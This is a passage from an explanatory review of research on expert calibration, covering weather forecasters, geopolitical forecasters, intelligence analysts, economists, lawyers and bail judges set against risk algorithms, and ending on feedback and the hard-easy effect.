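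In the cooler half of the year, the Weather Service's next-day forecasts had a Brier score of 0.090. Always forecasting the average rate of rain would have scored 0.170, so the forecasts removed 47% of the error. Forecasts made three days ahead still removed 33%. Almost all of the benefit came from resolution, and the penalty for miscalibration was roughly a tenth as large.

Even so, most of the Weather Service's probabilities failed the researchers' test of calibration. Among its next-day forecasts for the warmer months, only those of 10% and 90% passed. But the test was very strict. A probability passed only if the rate of rain fell within the range that chance would produce 99% of the time. For 10,000 forecasts of 50%, that range runs from 48.7% to 51.3%, so a probability that was off by two points would fail. The test also treated every forecast as independent, although one storm can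 cross a dozen stations in an afternoon.

Most of the Weather Service's errors were small. Adding five points to its next-day forecasts between 40% and 80% would have improved them. Bickel and colleagues attribute some of the error to rounding. The service states probabilities in steps of ten points, and if a forecaster says 40% for anything between 40% and 50%, the true rate will be about 45%. An error of five points is far smaller than the doctors' overestimates of pneumonia.

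The Weather Channel made larger errors, some of them deliberate. It avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed viewers would think the forecasters didn't know. But it rained in only about 22% of the periods studied, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual. When the channel's next-day forecast gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained 84% of the time, more often than when the forecast gave 80%.

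Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, had already found another error when they checked 169,163 forecasts for 42 American locations. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain later the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. They traced this error to the channel's software. The channel's meteorologists set the probabilities indirectly. They changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then changed the underlying numbers as little as possible to fit it. Any probability up to 29% fitted a dry forecast, so the program apparently treated all of them as nearly the same.

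None of these faults has much to do with how well meteorologists can judge the chance of rain. More seriously, CustomWeather's forecasts from the seventh day on, and the Weather Channel's for the eighth and ninth days, scored worse than forecasting the average rate of rain every time would have. In the warmer months, the Weather Channel's most common eight-day-ahead forecast for days that turned out rainy was a 60% chance of rain, but it also gave 60% for more than a fifth of the dry days.

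Forecasts become less informative the further ahead they look, but they can stay calibrated, because a forecaster can always predict the average rate. Bickel and Kim found that when the Weather Channel forecast the chance of rain nine days ahead, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time, whatever probability had been stated. To be well calibrated, the forecasts needed to stay within that range, but they ranged from 0% to 60%.

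These long-range forecasts also suggest what human forecasters contribute. Weather forecasters see computer-generated forecasts before making their own, so some of their good calibration comes from the computer. At the Weather Channel, people adjusted the computer's forecasts for up to about six days ahead and rarely changed those for later days. Forecast quality fell sharply at roughly the point where the adjustments stopped, so Bickel and Kim infer that the people had been adding considerable skill.

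That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because the unedited forecasts also looked further ahead. CustomWeather's forecasts got much worse at about the same number of days ahead, which its founder attributed to having only coarse data for those days. Human intervention also caused the error in the Weather Channel's same-day 20% forecasts. The weather record therefore shows how well calibrated people can be with good computer guidance, but not how they would do without it.

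### Geopolitics

Political experts have a much poorer record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from people who studied or commented on politics for a living and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average, with over 20 points for long-range forecasts in their own fields and about 3 points for short-range forecasts outside them. These forecasts differed in both range and subject, so expertise alone can't explain the gap. But people who forecast outside their fields were no less accurate than the specialists, so specialist knowledge was less useful than the specialists thought.

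Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, one of five research teams in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services. After two years the project was so far ahead that the agency stopped funding the other four teams.

Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years of the project. Forecasters predicted, for example, whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011 and who would win Taiwan's presidential election in January 2012. The agency left out events that it considered less than 10% or more than 90% likely, so few of the questions were easy. Forecasters divided 100% among the possible outcomes and could keep revising their answers until the question closed. The researchers measured a person's confidence as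 the highest probability they gave to any outcome.

On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident and were right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 2 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 3). Laboratory studies, mostly of general knowledge rather than forecasting, have found average overconfidence of about 9 points.

The project also tested whether training and teamwork improved forecasts, by randomly assigning people to work alone or in a team, and to receive training or not. The training, an hour-long online course taken before the first forecast, taught people to start from how often similar events had happened in the past, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution. People also took a quiz, rated their confidence in each answer and then saw how many they got right. Teams had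 about 15 members, who exchanged forecasts, reasons and criticism on a website and never had to meet.

| Group | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

(Some gaps differ slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.) Training cut overconfidence by about half among people who worked alone, mostly by making them less confident. Teamwork mainly made people more accurate. Training and teamwork together brought overconfidence down to about 1 point. Surprisingly, an hour's training still had an effect many months later, perhaps because the forecasters also received regular feedback through Brier scores.

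The forecasters did worst when they claimed to be certain, which they did in 7.8% of their forecasts. They were right 84% of the time when they claimed certainty, compared with 90% of the time when they were 95% confident. The extreme forecasts were least accurate when people made them soon after a question opened.

Moore and colleagues compare the forecasters with the meteorologists that Murphy and Winkler studied, whose average Brier score for next-day rain was 0.13. The forecasters averaged 0.14 in the last week before a question closed and 0.10 on the last day. This comparison is of limited value because the news has often removed most of the doubt by a week before the deadline, and because similar Brier scores don't imply similar calibration. Better evidence of good calibration is that the forecasters' confidence was close to their accuracy at most levels of confidence, and that both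 rose together as each question neared its closing date.

Forecasters who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not noticeably better calibrated or more accurate. In the second year, they rated which fifth their expertise fell in, compared with everyone else answering the question. Accurate ratings would have averaged 3, but theirs averaged 2.44. They thought they knew less than others while being slightly too sure of their own forecasts, the same combination Moore and Healy found on difficult tasks.

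The participants were volunteers interested enough in world affairs to spend hours each week on the questions, and about a quarter of them had PhDs. They were not chosen for knowing the subjects they forecast. Their calibration was good from the start and did not improve with years of experience. Even those who worked alone without training were only about 4 points overconfident, so training and teamwork explain only part of the difference from Tetlock's experts. A later section examines other explanations, including regular scoring and feedback.

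### Intelligence and security

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made in their work on the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts' finished reports expressed uncertainty in words, but the internal versions also gave a number out of 10. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. A manager reviewed each forecast, and analysts normally consulted other experts and officials. Two specialists from outside the division later determined what had happened.

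The analysts put 94% of their forecasts on the correct side of 50%. Their Brier score was 0.074, which comes apart into the pieces described earlier:

0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (resolution) + 0.240 (uncertainty) = 0.074

Resolution can never exceed uncertainty, so the analysts achieved 76% of the highest resolution possible. The best of Tetlock's political experts achieved about 20%.

On average the analysts were underconfident by 7.6 points. Events they thought probable happened more often than they said, and events they thought improbable happened less often. Mandel and Barnes describe the forecasts as well calibrated, and the typical gap between stated and actual rates was 25% smaller than for Tetlock's experts. But the Good Judgment Project's volunteers were better calibrated than the analysts, overconfident by only 2 or 3 points.

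The analysts' median underconfidence was 10.6 points on harder forecasts and 4.4 on easier ones. This is the reverse of the usual hard-easy effect, in which people are more underconfident on easier questions. Underconfidence was also greater on subjects that mattered more to policy makers. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts are cautious out of professional habit, since they have to defend their forecasts to managers and to skeptical readers in government. But the analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they weren't simply being noncommittal.

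Easy questions may still explain the underconfidence, although Mandel and Barnes argue that this pattern rules them out. The analysts were very good at separating events that happened from events that didn't, even on the harder forecasts. They scored about 91% on the same scale on which emergency doctors scored 87% for heart attacks. Even the harder forecasts may therefore have been fairly easy compared with the tournament's questions.

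Because the error was consistent, it was easy to correct. Mandel and Barnes converted each probability to odds, raised the odds to a power (2.2 worked best), and converted the result back. A forecast of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes odds of about 11 to 1, or 92%. This reduced the typical gap between stated and actual rates from 12.7 points to 4.2. A simpler version that used only the analysts' own scale reduced the gap to 4.6 points. But it turned every 90% into 100%, and the logarithmic score gives an unlimited penalty if even one event forecast at 100% doesn't happen. Mandel and Barnes chose the power using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so the correction would probably help less with new forecasts.

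Mandel and Barnes could only score forecasts that were clear enough to check. About 16% of the analysts' unconditional forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", and about 20% of those with numbers had ambiguous outcomes. The Brier score rose to 0.097 when Mandel and Barnes counted the vague forecasts as 50%, and to 0.090 when they gave the ambiguous outcomes partial credit, but both scores are still good.

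The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (not the Friedman who tested doctors' diagnoses) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending military colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States. In most classes, over 90% took part. Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

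Statements that the officials called 90% likely were true 58% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the value of that knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

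Friedman also compares the officials with 775 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and with early results from the Good Judgment Project:

| Stated probability | True: officials | True: Mechanical Turk | True: Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The Mechanical Turk group answered the same survey as one class of officials and was about as poorly calibrated. The tournament's forecasters answered different questions, so the last column is less directly comparable.

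The officials were especially prone to believe statements put to them. Friedman tested this by giving different people opposite versions of the same question, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram or the other way round. The average probabilities for two opposite statements should add up to 100% at most, but they added up to 110%. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters couldn't make this mistake within a question, because they had to divide 100% among all the outcomes.

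The surveyed officials were also overconfident when they expressed uncertainty in words, as they normally do, and when they predicted events rather than assessed facts. When Friedman had some of them use the US intelligence community's standard phrases, statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. The officials also made about 2,500 forecasts and were even more overconfident on those, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

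Friedman then tried to reduce the overconfidence. Before answering, a random group of 689 officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. They also saw a graph of the results. Going through this material took two minutes on average. Their Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see it. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution, as the average distance of answers from 50% fell from 28 percentage points to 23.

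That is a good improvement for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still scored worse than someone who answers 50% every time. Friedman surveyed each person only once, so nobody knows whether the effect would last, as the effect of the tournament's training did. The training may only have reminded people to be careful for the next half hour.

The most obvious explanation for the conflict is that the two studies measured different things. The Canadian forecasts were careful judgments that colleagues and managers had reviewed, while the officials gave quick answers to a survey. Friedman suggests that an organization may restrain its members' natural overconfidence and even overcorrect it. If so, both results could be right, because officials could be overconfident in their first impressions and become cautious after careful review.

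Review can't be the whole explanation, though. Friedman cites an analysis of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal reports that many people review. These judgments were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. Another analysis, of 99 forecasts by US intelligence analysts, found overconfidence on some subjects, underconfidence on others and poor calibration overall. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* cites experiments in which intelligence analysts were underconfident even though there was no report for a manager to review.

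The choice of questions probably also matters. The Canadian analysts wrote their own forecasts about a region they knew well, and could leave out anything they found too uncertain to predict. Friedman chose the questions for the officials, who came from many countries and professions. A naval officer, for example, might have had little idea how many refugees had left Venezuela. None of these studies gave the same people both tasks, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the difference comes from review, the questions or the people.

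Quick judgments still matter because officials in a crisis may have no time for anything else. Friedman argues that even senior leaders often rely on intuition, citing the Bush administration's assumption that American forces could easily stabilize Iraq after the 2003 invasion. But correcting an official's probabilities requires knowing how that official produced them. Friedman advises treating a 90% judgment as closer to 60%, while Mandel and Barnes's correction would move a 75% judgment up to about 90%. Applying either correction to the other group would make its forecasts worse, and Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy their correction without first studying the agencies' own forecasts.

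### Economics

Since 1968, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected economists' predictions for the US economy. Participants assign probabilities to several ranges that a figure such as inflation might fall into. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a University of California, Berkeley study of 16,559 of these forecasts. The economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

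The problem is that the economists' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 30 percentage points, more than ten times the gap in the Good Judgment Project. Being right 23% of the time is not bad in itself, since there were many ranges to choose from. The economists were too sure of their forecasts, an error called overprecision, but a summary of the same study in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal (2024) reports little sign that they were too optimistic about the economy.

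Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used the same survey, with forecasts from 1982 to 2022, to compare the uncertainty that forecasters stated with the size of their later errors. In Liberty Street Economics (2024), the bank's research blog, they report that the two matched on average for forecasts of less than a year ahead but not for longer ones. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) explains that forecasters underestimate how much conditions can change over a longer period.

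The New York economists also asked whether forecasters know when the economy has become harder to predict. Again, they found that forecasters do when predicting less than a year ahead, but not when predicting further out. When the pandemic struck in 2020, forecasters' average stated uncertainty about economic growth doubled. But according to Liberty Street Economics, forecasters differ from one another in how uncertain they are by much more than the average changes over time.

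This makes the good short-range result harder to interpret. If some forecasters state far too little uncertainty and others far too much, their errors can cancel out in the average, as the imaginary physician's did. This may also help reconcile the New York result with the Berkeley one, which combined forecasts made at different time horizons and counted how often they were right. Adam, Kuang and Xie's *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* uses data from the same survey to support another possibility, that forecasters put too much trust in information that isn't public.

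Finance executives did badly on a similar task. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey used ten years of quarterly surveys at Duke University, in which executives forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The researchers examined more than 13,300 forecasts, according to Carrier Management (2013). The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time, so the ranges missed more than three times as often as they should have.

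The 13,000 forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same number. Ten years of quarterly surveys supply only about 40 outcomes, and these overlap because each covers a full year. A single stock market crash can therefore fall outside hundreds of ranges at once. People also tend to look more overconfident when they give ranges than when they give probabilities, for disputed reasons that a later section covers. Still, the 80% ranges contained the outcome only 36% of the time, and neither point is likely to explain all of that gap. Ben-David said that the overconfidence was linked to decisions at the executives' companies, so it was not just a result of how they answered the survey.

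## Lawyers' predictions and judges' decisions

Lawyers advise clients to settle or go to trial based partly on how likely they think a win is, and researchers can ask them for that probability. Judges also act on predictions, such as whether someone awaiting trial will turn up in court, but they seldom state them as probabilities, so researchers mostly infer them from the judges' decisions.

### Lawyers

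*Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) studied 481 lawyers from 44 American states, each with a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum outcome that would count as a win and gave the probability of achieving at least that outcome. The researchers telephoned the lawyers again after their cases ended.

The lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance on average, and 57% of them reached their goal. They were overconfident by 7 points, which is worse than the Good Judgment Project's volunteers and slightly better than the French doctors who judged headaches. Some groups of lawyers made larger errors, in both directions. The 65 lawyers who put their chances at 45% or lower gave an average of 27% and succeeded 48% of the time. The 162 who said between 46% and 65% were about right. The 254 who said more than 65% were overconfident, and the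 error generally grew with their confidence. Highly confident civil lawyers, for example, gave an average of 81% and succeeded 63% of the time.

These very confident lawyers put their chance of winning 54 percentage points higher than the least confident lawyers did, but their success rate was only about 15 points higher. A client with a very confident lawyer does have a better case than a client with a pessimistic one, but the difference is much smaller than the lawyers think.

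| Side | Stated chance | Reached the goal | Later said they had reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| Civil defendant | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| Prosecution | 73% | 67% | 77% |
| Criminal defence | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| All | 64% | 57% | 66% |

Lawyers for civil plaintiffs were the most overconfident. Female lawyers' average confidence (65%) nearly matched their success rate (64%), while male lawyers were overconfident by about 9 points. Chance could explain the difference between men's and women's success rates.

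Some of these failures may not be prediction errors. The lawyers chose their own goals, and 59% of the cases settled. A client who needs money quickly may accept less than the lawyer's minimum even if the case is as strong as the lawyer thought. Also, 331 of the 859 lawyers who made a prediction dropped out of the study because their trials were postponed until after it ended, and postponed cases may turn out differently from the rest.

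More experienced lawyers were no better calibrated. Those with more than ten years in practice were 63% confident and succeeded 55% of the time, while those with ten years or fewer were 65% confident and succeeded 57% of the time. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that senior lawyers may take harder cases, which would hide any improvement. They measured experience only by years in practice, not by how many similar cases a lawyer had handled, and they cite a Dutch study in which specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners.

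The researchers also tried to reduce the overconfidence by asking 212 of the lawyers to give reasons why they might fail before stating their chances, a technique that had worked in earlier studies with general knowledge questions. Average confidence was 64.3% both in this group and among the other 269 lawyers. Eighteen of the 212 couldn't or wouldn't give a single reason. The rest usually started with the facts of the case, the judge or the jury, and only 3% started with the skill or preparation of the lawyers on either side.

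The last column of the table suggests one reason why experience doesn't help. In follow-up interviews, the researchers asked the lawyers whether they had reached their minimum goal, but didn't remind them what it was. Two-thirds said yes, so by their own account the lawyers as a group had been slightly underconfident. Of the 208 who had fallen short, two-thirds were pleased with the result. A lawyer who remembers a missed goal as met gets little useful feedback, a problem discussed in a later section.

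### Asking judges

Judges have occasionally recorded their predictions. Gottfredson (1999), in *Effects of Judges' Sentencing Decisions on Criminal Careers*, followed 962 people whom 18 New Jersey judges had sentenced for serious crimes in 1976 and 1977. When sentencing, the judges noted how likely they thought each person was to offend again, and Gottfredson traced the offenders' arrests over the next 20 years.

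The judges' predictions accounted for about 6% of the variation in new arrests. A statistical formula accounted for 23%, but it had an unfair advantage because Gottfredson built it from the records of the same 962 people. Seven judges' predictions of new crimes showed no relationship to what happened, but each judge sentenced only about 50 of these people, too few to reliably reveal a weak relationship.

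These figures measure how well the judges separated people who would be arrested again from people who wouldn't, and reveal almost nothing about calibration.

### Inferring beliefs from decisions

Economists have tried to infer judges' beliefs from bail decisions, in which a judge either releases a defendant until trial or jails them, often by setting bail they can't pay. This is difficult because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court. Also, a judge who detains many people may think they are risky, or may mind missed court dates more than other judges do.

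Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, sets out a way around both problems. The method relies on New York's bail judges rotating through shifts. Among cases in the same courtroom at about the same time, chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets, so strict and lenient judges see equally risky defendants.

Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each get 100 defendants with similar records. The strict judge releases 60, and 5 of them miss court. The lenient judge releases 95, and 12 of them miss court. If both judges had released everyone, between 12 and 17 of each hundred would have missed court, depending on what the lenient judge's five detained defendants would have done. Five of the strict judge's hundred missed court, so between 7 and 12 of the 40 people she detained would have done so, which is 30% at most.

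Now suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants with worse records, and 35% of them miss court. She has released people with a 35% risk while detaining people whose risk was no more than 30%, which no decision threshold can justify. If she had predicted correctly, everyone she released would have been below her threshold and everyone she detained above it, so the people she released could not be riskier on average than the people she detained. This is true even if she noticed something in the courtroom that the records leave out, because that information should have helped her sort people correctly.

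The judge could still defend herself by saying that she has different thresholds for different people. She might be more lenient with the young, for example, because jail does them more harm. Rambachan therefore compares only defendants whom the judge would have no reason except risk to treat differently, such as those of the same race and age group. The researcher has to decide which characteristics may affect the threshold. Rambachan proves that if every characteristic may affect it, no pattern of decisions has to count as a mistake, provided that the detained defendants could have been at least as risky as the released ones. A finding that judges mispredict therefore always depends on an assumption about what they care about.

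The method also can't distinguish a judge who overstates every risk in the same way from an accurate judge who is strict. A judge whose estimates are always double the true risk, and who detains anyone she puts above 40%, makes the same decisions as an accurate judge who detains anyone above 20%.

### Bail judges in New York

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, a 2024 report for the University of Chicago Crime Lab, Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, at least 5,000 each. The judges released 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear.

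The records contain so many details that sorting defendants by all of them would leave about four cases in each group. Rambachan and Ludwig instead trained a statistical model on defendants whom other judges had released, and used its predictions to sort the 25 judges' defendants into ten levels of risk. The model was only moderately good at separating defendants who missed court from those who didn't. It scored 69% on the same scale on which doctors scored 67% for sore throats.

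Even so, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes, meaning no threshold that varied only with race and age could explain their decisions. The share was 24% when the threshold could vary only with race, and 32% when it could vary with race and the seriousness of the charge.

These figures are cautious because Rambachan and Ludwig corrected for the failures expected by chance when 25 judges are tested separately. Before the correction, 12 of the 25 judges (48%) failed when the threshold could vary with race and age. Chance would produce only one or two failures, so the true share of judges who make mistakes is probably well above 20%. The test may also have been too weak to detect mistakes by some of the judges who passed.

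The judges who failed underestimated the difference in risk between the safest and the riskiest defendants. Their clearest mistakes all concerned defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth, and Rambachan and Ludwig found no violations when they tested only the defendants in between. For at least three-quarters of these judges, the largest mistake involved Black defendants.

The two errors look like opposites, since the lawyers' probabilities were too far apart and the judges' beliefs were too close together. But the comparison is loose, because the method used for judges measures only the relative gap between two beliefs. In an example from Rambachan, two groups have true risks of 80% and 20%. The method gives the same result for a judge who believes the risks are 67% and 33% as for one who believes they are 75% and 43%. A calibration curve would distinguish these judges, but nobody can draw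 one from release decisions.

A wish to prevent crime doesn't seem to explain the judges' mistakes. New York's rules at the time allowed them to consider only the risk of missing court, but counting a new arrest as a failure too makes the judges look worse, with at least 64% making systematic mistakes. Unrecorded hardship is harder to rule out. A defendant who is the only carer for small children might be more likely to miss court, and a judge who learned about the children in the courtroom might be more reluctant to jail her. The test could then count a merciful decision as a bad prediction.

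The judges also seem to have had information that the model lacked. Rambachan estimated the effect of replacing the judges who made mistakes with a statistical rule, using a measure that combines missed court dates with the number of people in jail. Using the rule only for the safest and riskiest defendants never made the outcome worse and improved it by up to 20%. Using it for everyone made the outcome up to 25% worse under some weightings of the two. New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so none of these figures describe its judges today.

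### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. Before deciding, the judges saw a recommendation to release or detain the defendant from an algorithm that scores the risk of missing court or being arrested again. They went against the recommendation in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

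The researchers held the release rate fixed to separate a judge's leniency from her skill. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Any difference then comes from which defendants she released, since the number is the same. The researchers again relied on near-random assignment to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. They plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the people that judge released, and extended the line to an imaginary judge who releases everyone.

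Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The version of their paper that the Review of Economic Studies accepted has the same 90% and 10% figures.

More startlingly, they estimate that 69% of the judges would have had less misconduct if they had chosen at random whom to release. This is much less certain, with a margin of error running from about 41% to 97%. The extended line implies that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. The people in jail would then have been safer than the people outside. But if the true figure for all defendants were only 1.2 points higher, the two groups would be equally risky, and an error of that size would not be surprising. (Another way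 of extending the line gave 13.5%, which is worse for the judges.)

The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient real judge and assumed the best about the judges beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The figure was 91% when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. These results depend mostly on near-random assignment, without which the data would be compatible with any figure from 0% to 98%.

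Missing information is less of a worry in this city than in New York, because the judges generally decided before the hearing from a written report that the researchers also had. The hearing itself usually lasted under five minutes, with the defendant on a video screen. The judges may still have had other motives. By law they could consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who jails the wrong people is failing at her legal task whatever her motive, but bad prediction may not be the cause.

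An algorithm's recommendation can give judges another motive. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the personal consequences judges face for their decisions. For example, a judge may worry less about being blamed for a release that the algorithm supported, and so decide differently even though her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

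Angelova and colleagues found that the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used its scores in much the same way. They differed in how they used other information. The worse judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. As with the lawyers, years of experience didn't distinguish the better judges from the worse ones.

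The worse judges also reacted to events that had little to do with the defendant in front of them. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while out on release, usually granted by a different judge, they released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rates barely changed after such cases.

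## Why some experts are well calibrated and others are not

Weather forecasters and the volunteers in the geopolitical tournament stated probabilities that roughly matched what happened, while doctors estimating pneumonia and economists forecasting a year ahead were far off. Researchers have tried to explain such differences by feedback, question difficulty, how the questions were chosen, and the incentives of the person answering. No single explanation fits all the evidence, and some of the overconfidence in earlier studies probably came from how researchers ran them.

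### Feedback

The usual explanation is that people become well calibrated by repeatedly stating a numerical probability and soon learning what happened. Weather forecasters can do this every day, but doctors seldom can.

Experienced bridge players are a favourite example of well-calibrated experts. In this card game, two pairs bid for a contract, a promise to win a certain number of rounds, and then play the hand. Within minutes everyone knows whether the winning bidder kept the promise. In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren had players estimate the chance of success before play began. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, list Keren's experienced players alongside meteorologists and racetrack bettors as people who get prompt feedback and have excellent calibration.

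But amateur bridge players get the same prompt feedback, and they were poorly calibrated when Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated Keren's study at four tournaments in Warsaw. The 190 players made 2,318 forecasts. Contracts they called certain or nearly certain succeeded about 75% of the time, and those they called impossible or very unlikely still succeeded about 40% of the time. Top players may be better at working out the odds, or may have played enough hands to learn them. Practice at stating probabilities doesn't seem to explain the difference, since neither group normally does this at the table.

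Trials with doctors have had mixed results. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2018 trial by Nederhand and colleagues in which doctors and medical students diagnosed three cases. Those who then saw the correct diagnoses were better calibrated on three new cases. But the cases were easy, and someone who learns that she is nearly always right can look well calibrated by stating high confidence every time, without judging any case individually.

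Kuhn and colleagues tried the same kind of feedback with harder cases. They had 69 residents in general practice diagnose 12 written cases, and showed a random half of the residents the correct answer after each one. The residents got only 42% right, and feedback didn't improve their calibration. Residents who received feedback were less confident in their right diagnoses than those who didn't, but about equally confident in their wrong ones. On a nine-point scale, the difference in confidence between right and wrong diagnoses was 1.2 points without feedback and only 0.8 points with it. The residents may have responded to their mistakes by becoming more cautious about everything, including the cases they understood. This is tentative, because the researchers decided to separate right from wrong diagnoses only after the main analysis.

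Feedback looked more successful in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023). Dutch medical interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays and either got no feedback, were told whether they were right, or were given the correct diagnosis with an explanation. They then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | Right on the next ten | Average confidence (0 to 10) |
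|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 |
| Correct diagnosis, explained | 68% | 6.4 |

If 5.7 out of 10 means 57%, the interns without feedback were overconfident by about 8 points, and both of the other groups were slightly underconfident. The interns with feedback became more confident, but their calibration improved because they had learned to read X-rays and their accuracy caught up with their confidence. Staal and colleagues reported no improvement on difficult X-rays, but the test included only two. Their main measure was how closely confidence tracked accuracy from one intern to the next, so a group in which everyone was 30 points too confident could get a perfect score.

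None of these trials showed doctors how their stated confidence compared with their record, as a Brier score does for forecasters. Kelly and Mandel's review of earlier research suggests that this kind of feedback often improves calibration. Showing people only the right answers has worked less consistently and has sometimes turned overconfidence into underconfidence.

Twelve cases are also too few to learn much from. Suppose a doctor says she is 80% sure of every diagnosis but is right 60% of the time. She should expect about seven right diagnoses out of twelve, but a perfectly calibrated doctor who says 80% would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. A doctor who spreads her twelve answers over several levels of confidence learns even less about each level. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can collect hundreds of outcomes in a year.

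Long practice with scored forecasts probably does help, but the tournament's volunteers were well calibrated from the start, before they had received any scores.

### Hard questions and random error

Psychologists have known about the hard-easy effect since the 1970s. On questions with two possible answers, people tend to be overconfident when they get fewer than about 75% right and underconfident when they get more right. Many researchers took the effect as evidence of a flaw in reasoning, such as a habit of searching memory only for facts that support one's answer. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) drew attention to a simpler possibility, that random error in people's judgments could produce the effect.

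A hypothetical expert diagnoses 800 cases. Her diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right in half of them and an 80% chance in the other half. She reports the true chance half the time, and otherwise she is 20 points too high or too low, equally often, so she has no tendency to exaggerate. Of the 400 cases with a true chance of 60%, she reports 60% for 200, 80% for 100 and 40% for 100. Of the 400 with a true chance of 80%, she reports 80% for 200, 100% for 100 and 60% for 100.

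| She reports | Cases | Diagnoses that prove right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 60% | 300 | 120 + 80 = 200 | 67% |
| 80% | 300 | 160 + 60 = 220 | 73% |
| 100% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

She looks overconfident when she reports 80% or 100% and underconfident when she reports 40% or 60%. But her average report is 70%, and 70% of her diagnoses are right. Of her 300 reports of 80%, 100 are for cases she overrated. No underrated cases balance them, because none of her diagnoses is really certain. Her ECE is 0.10, the same as that of the physician in the first section, who really was overconfident.

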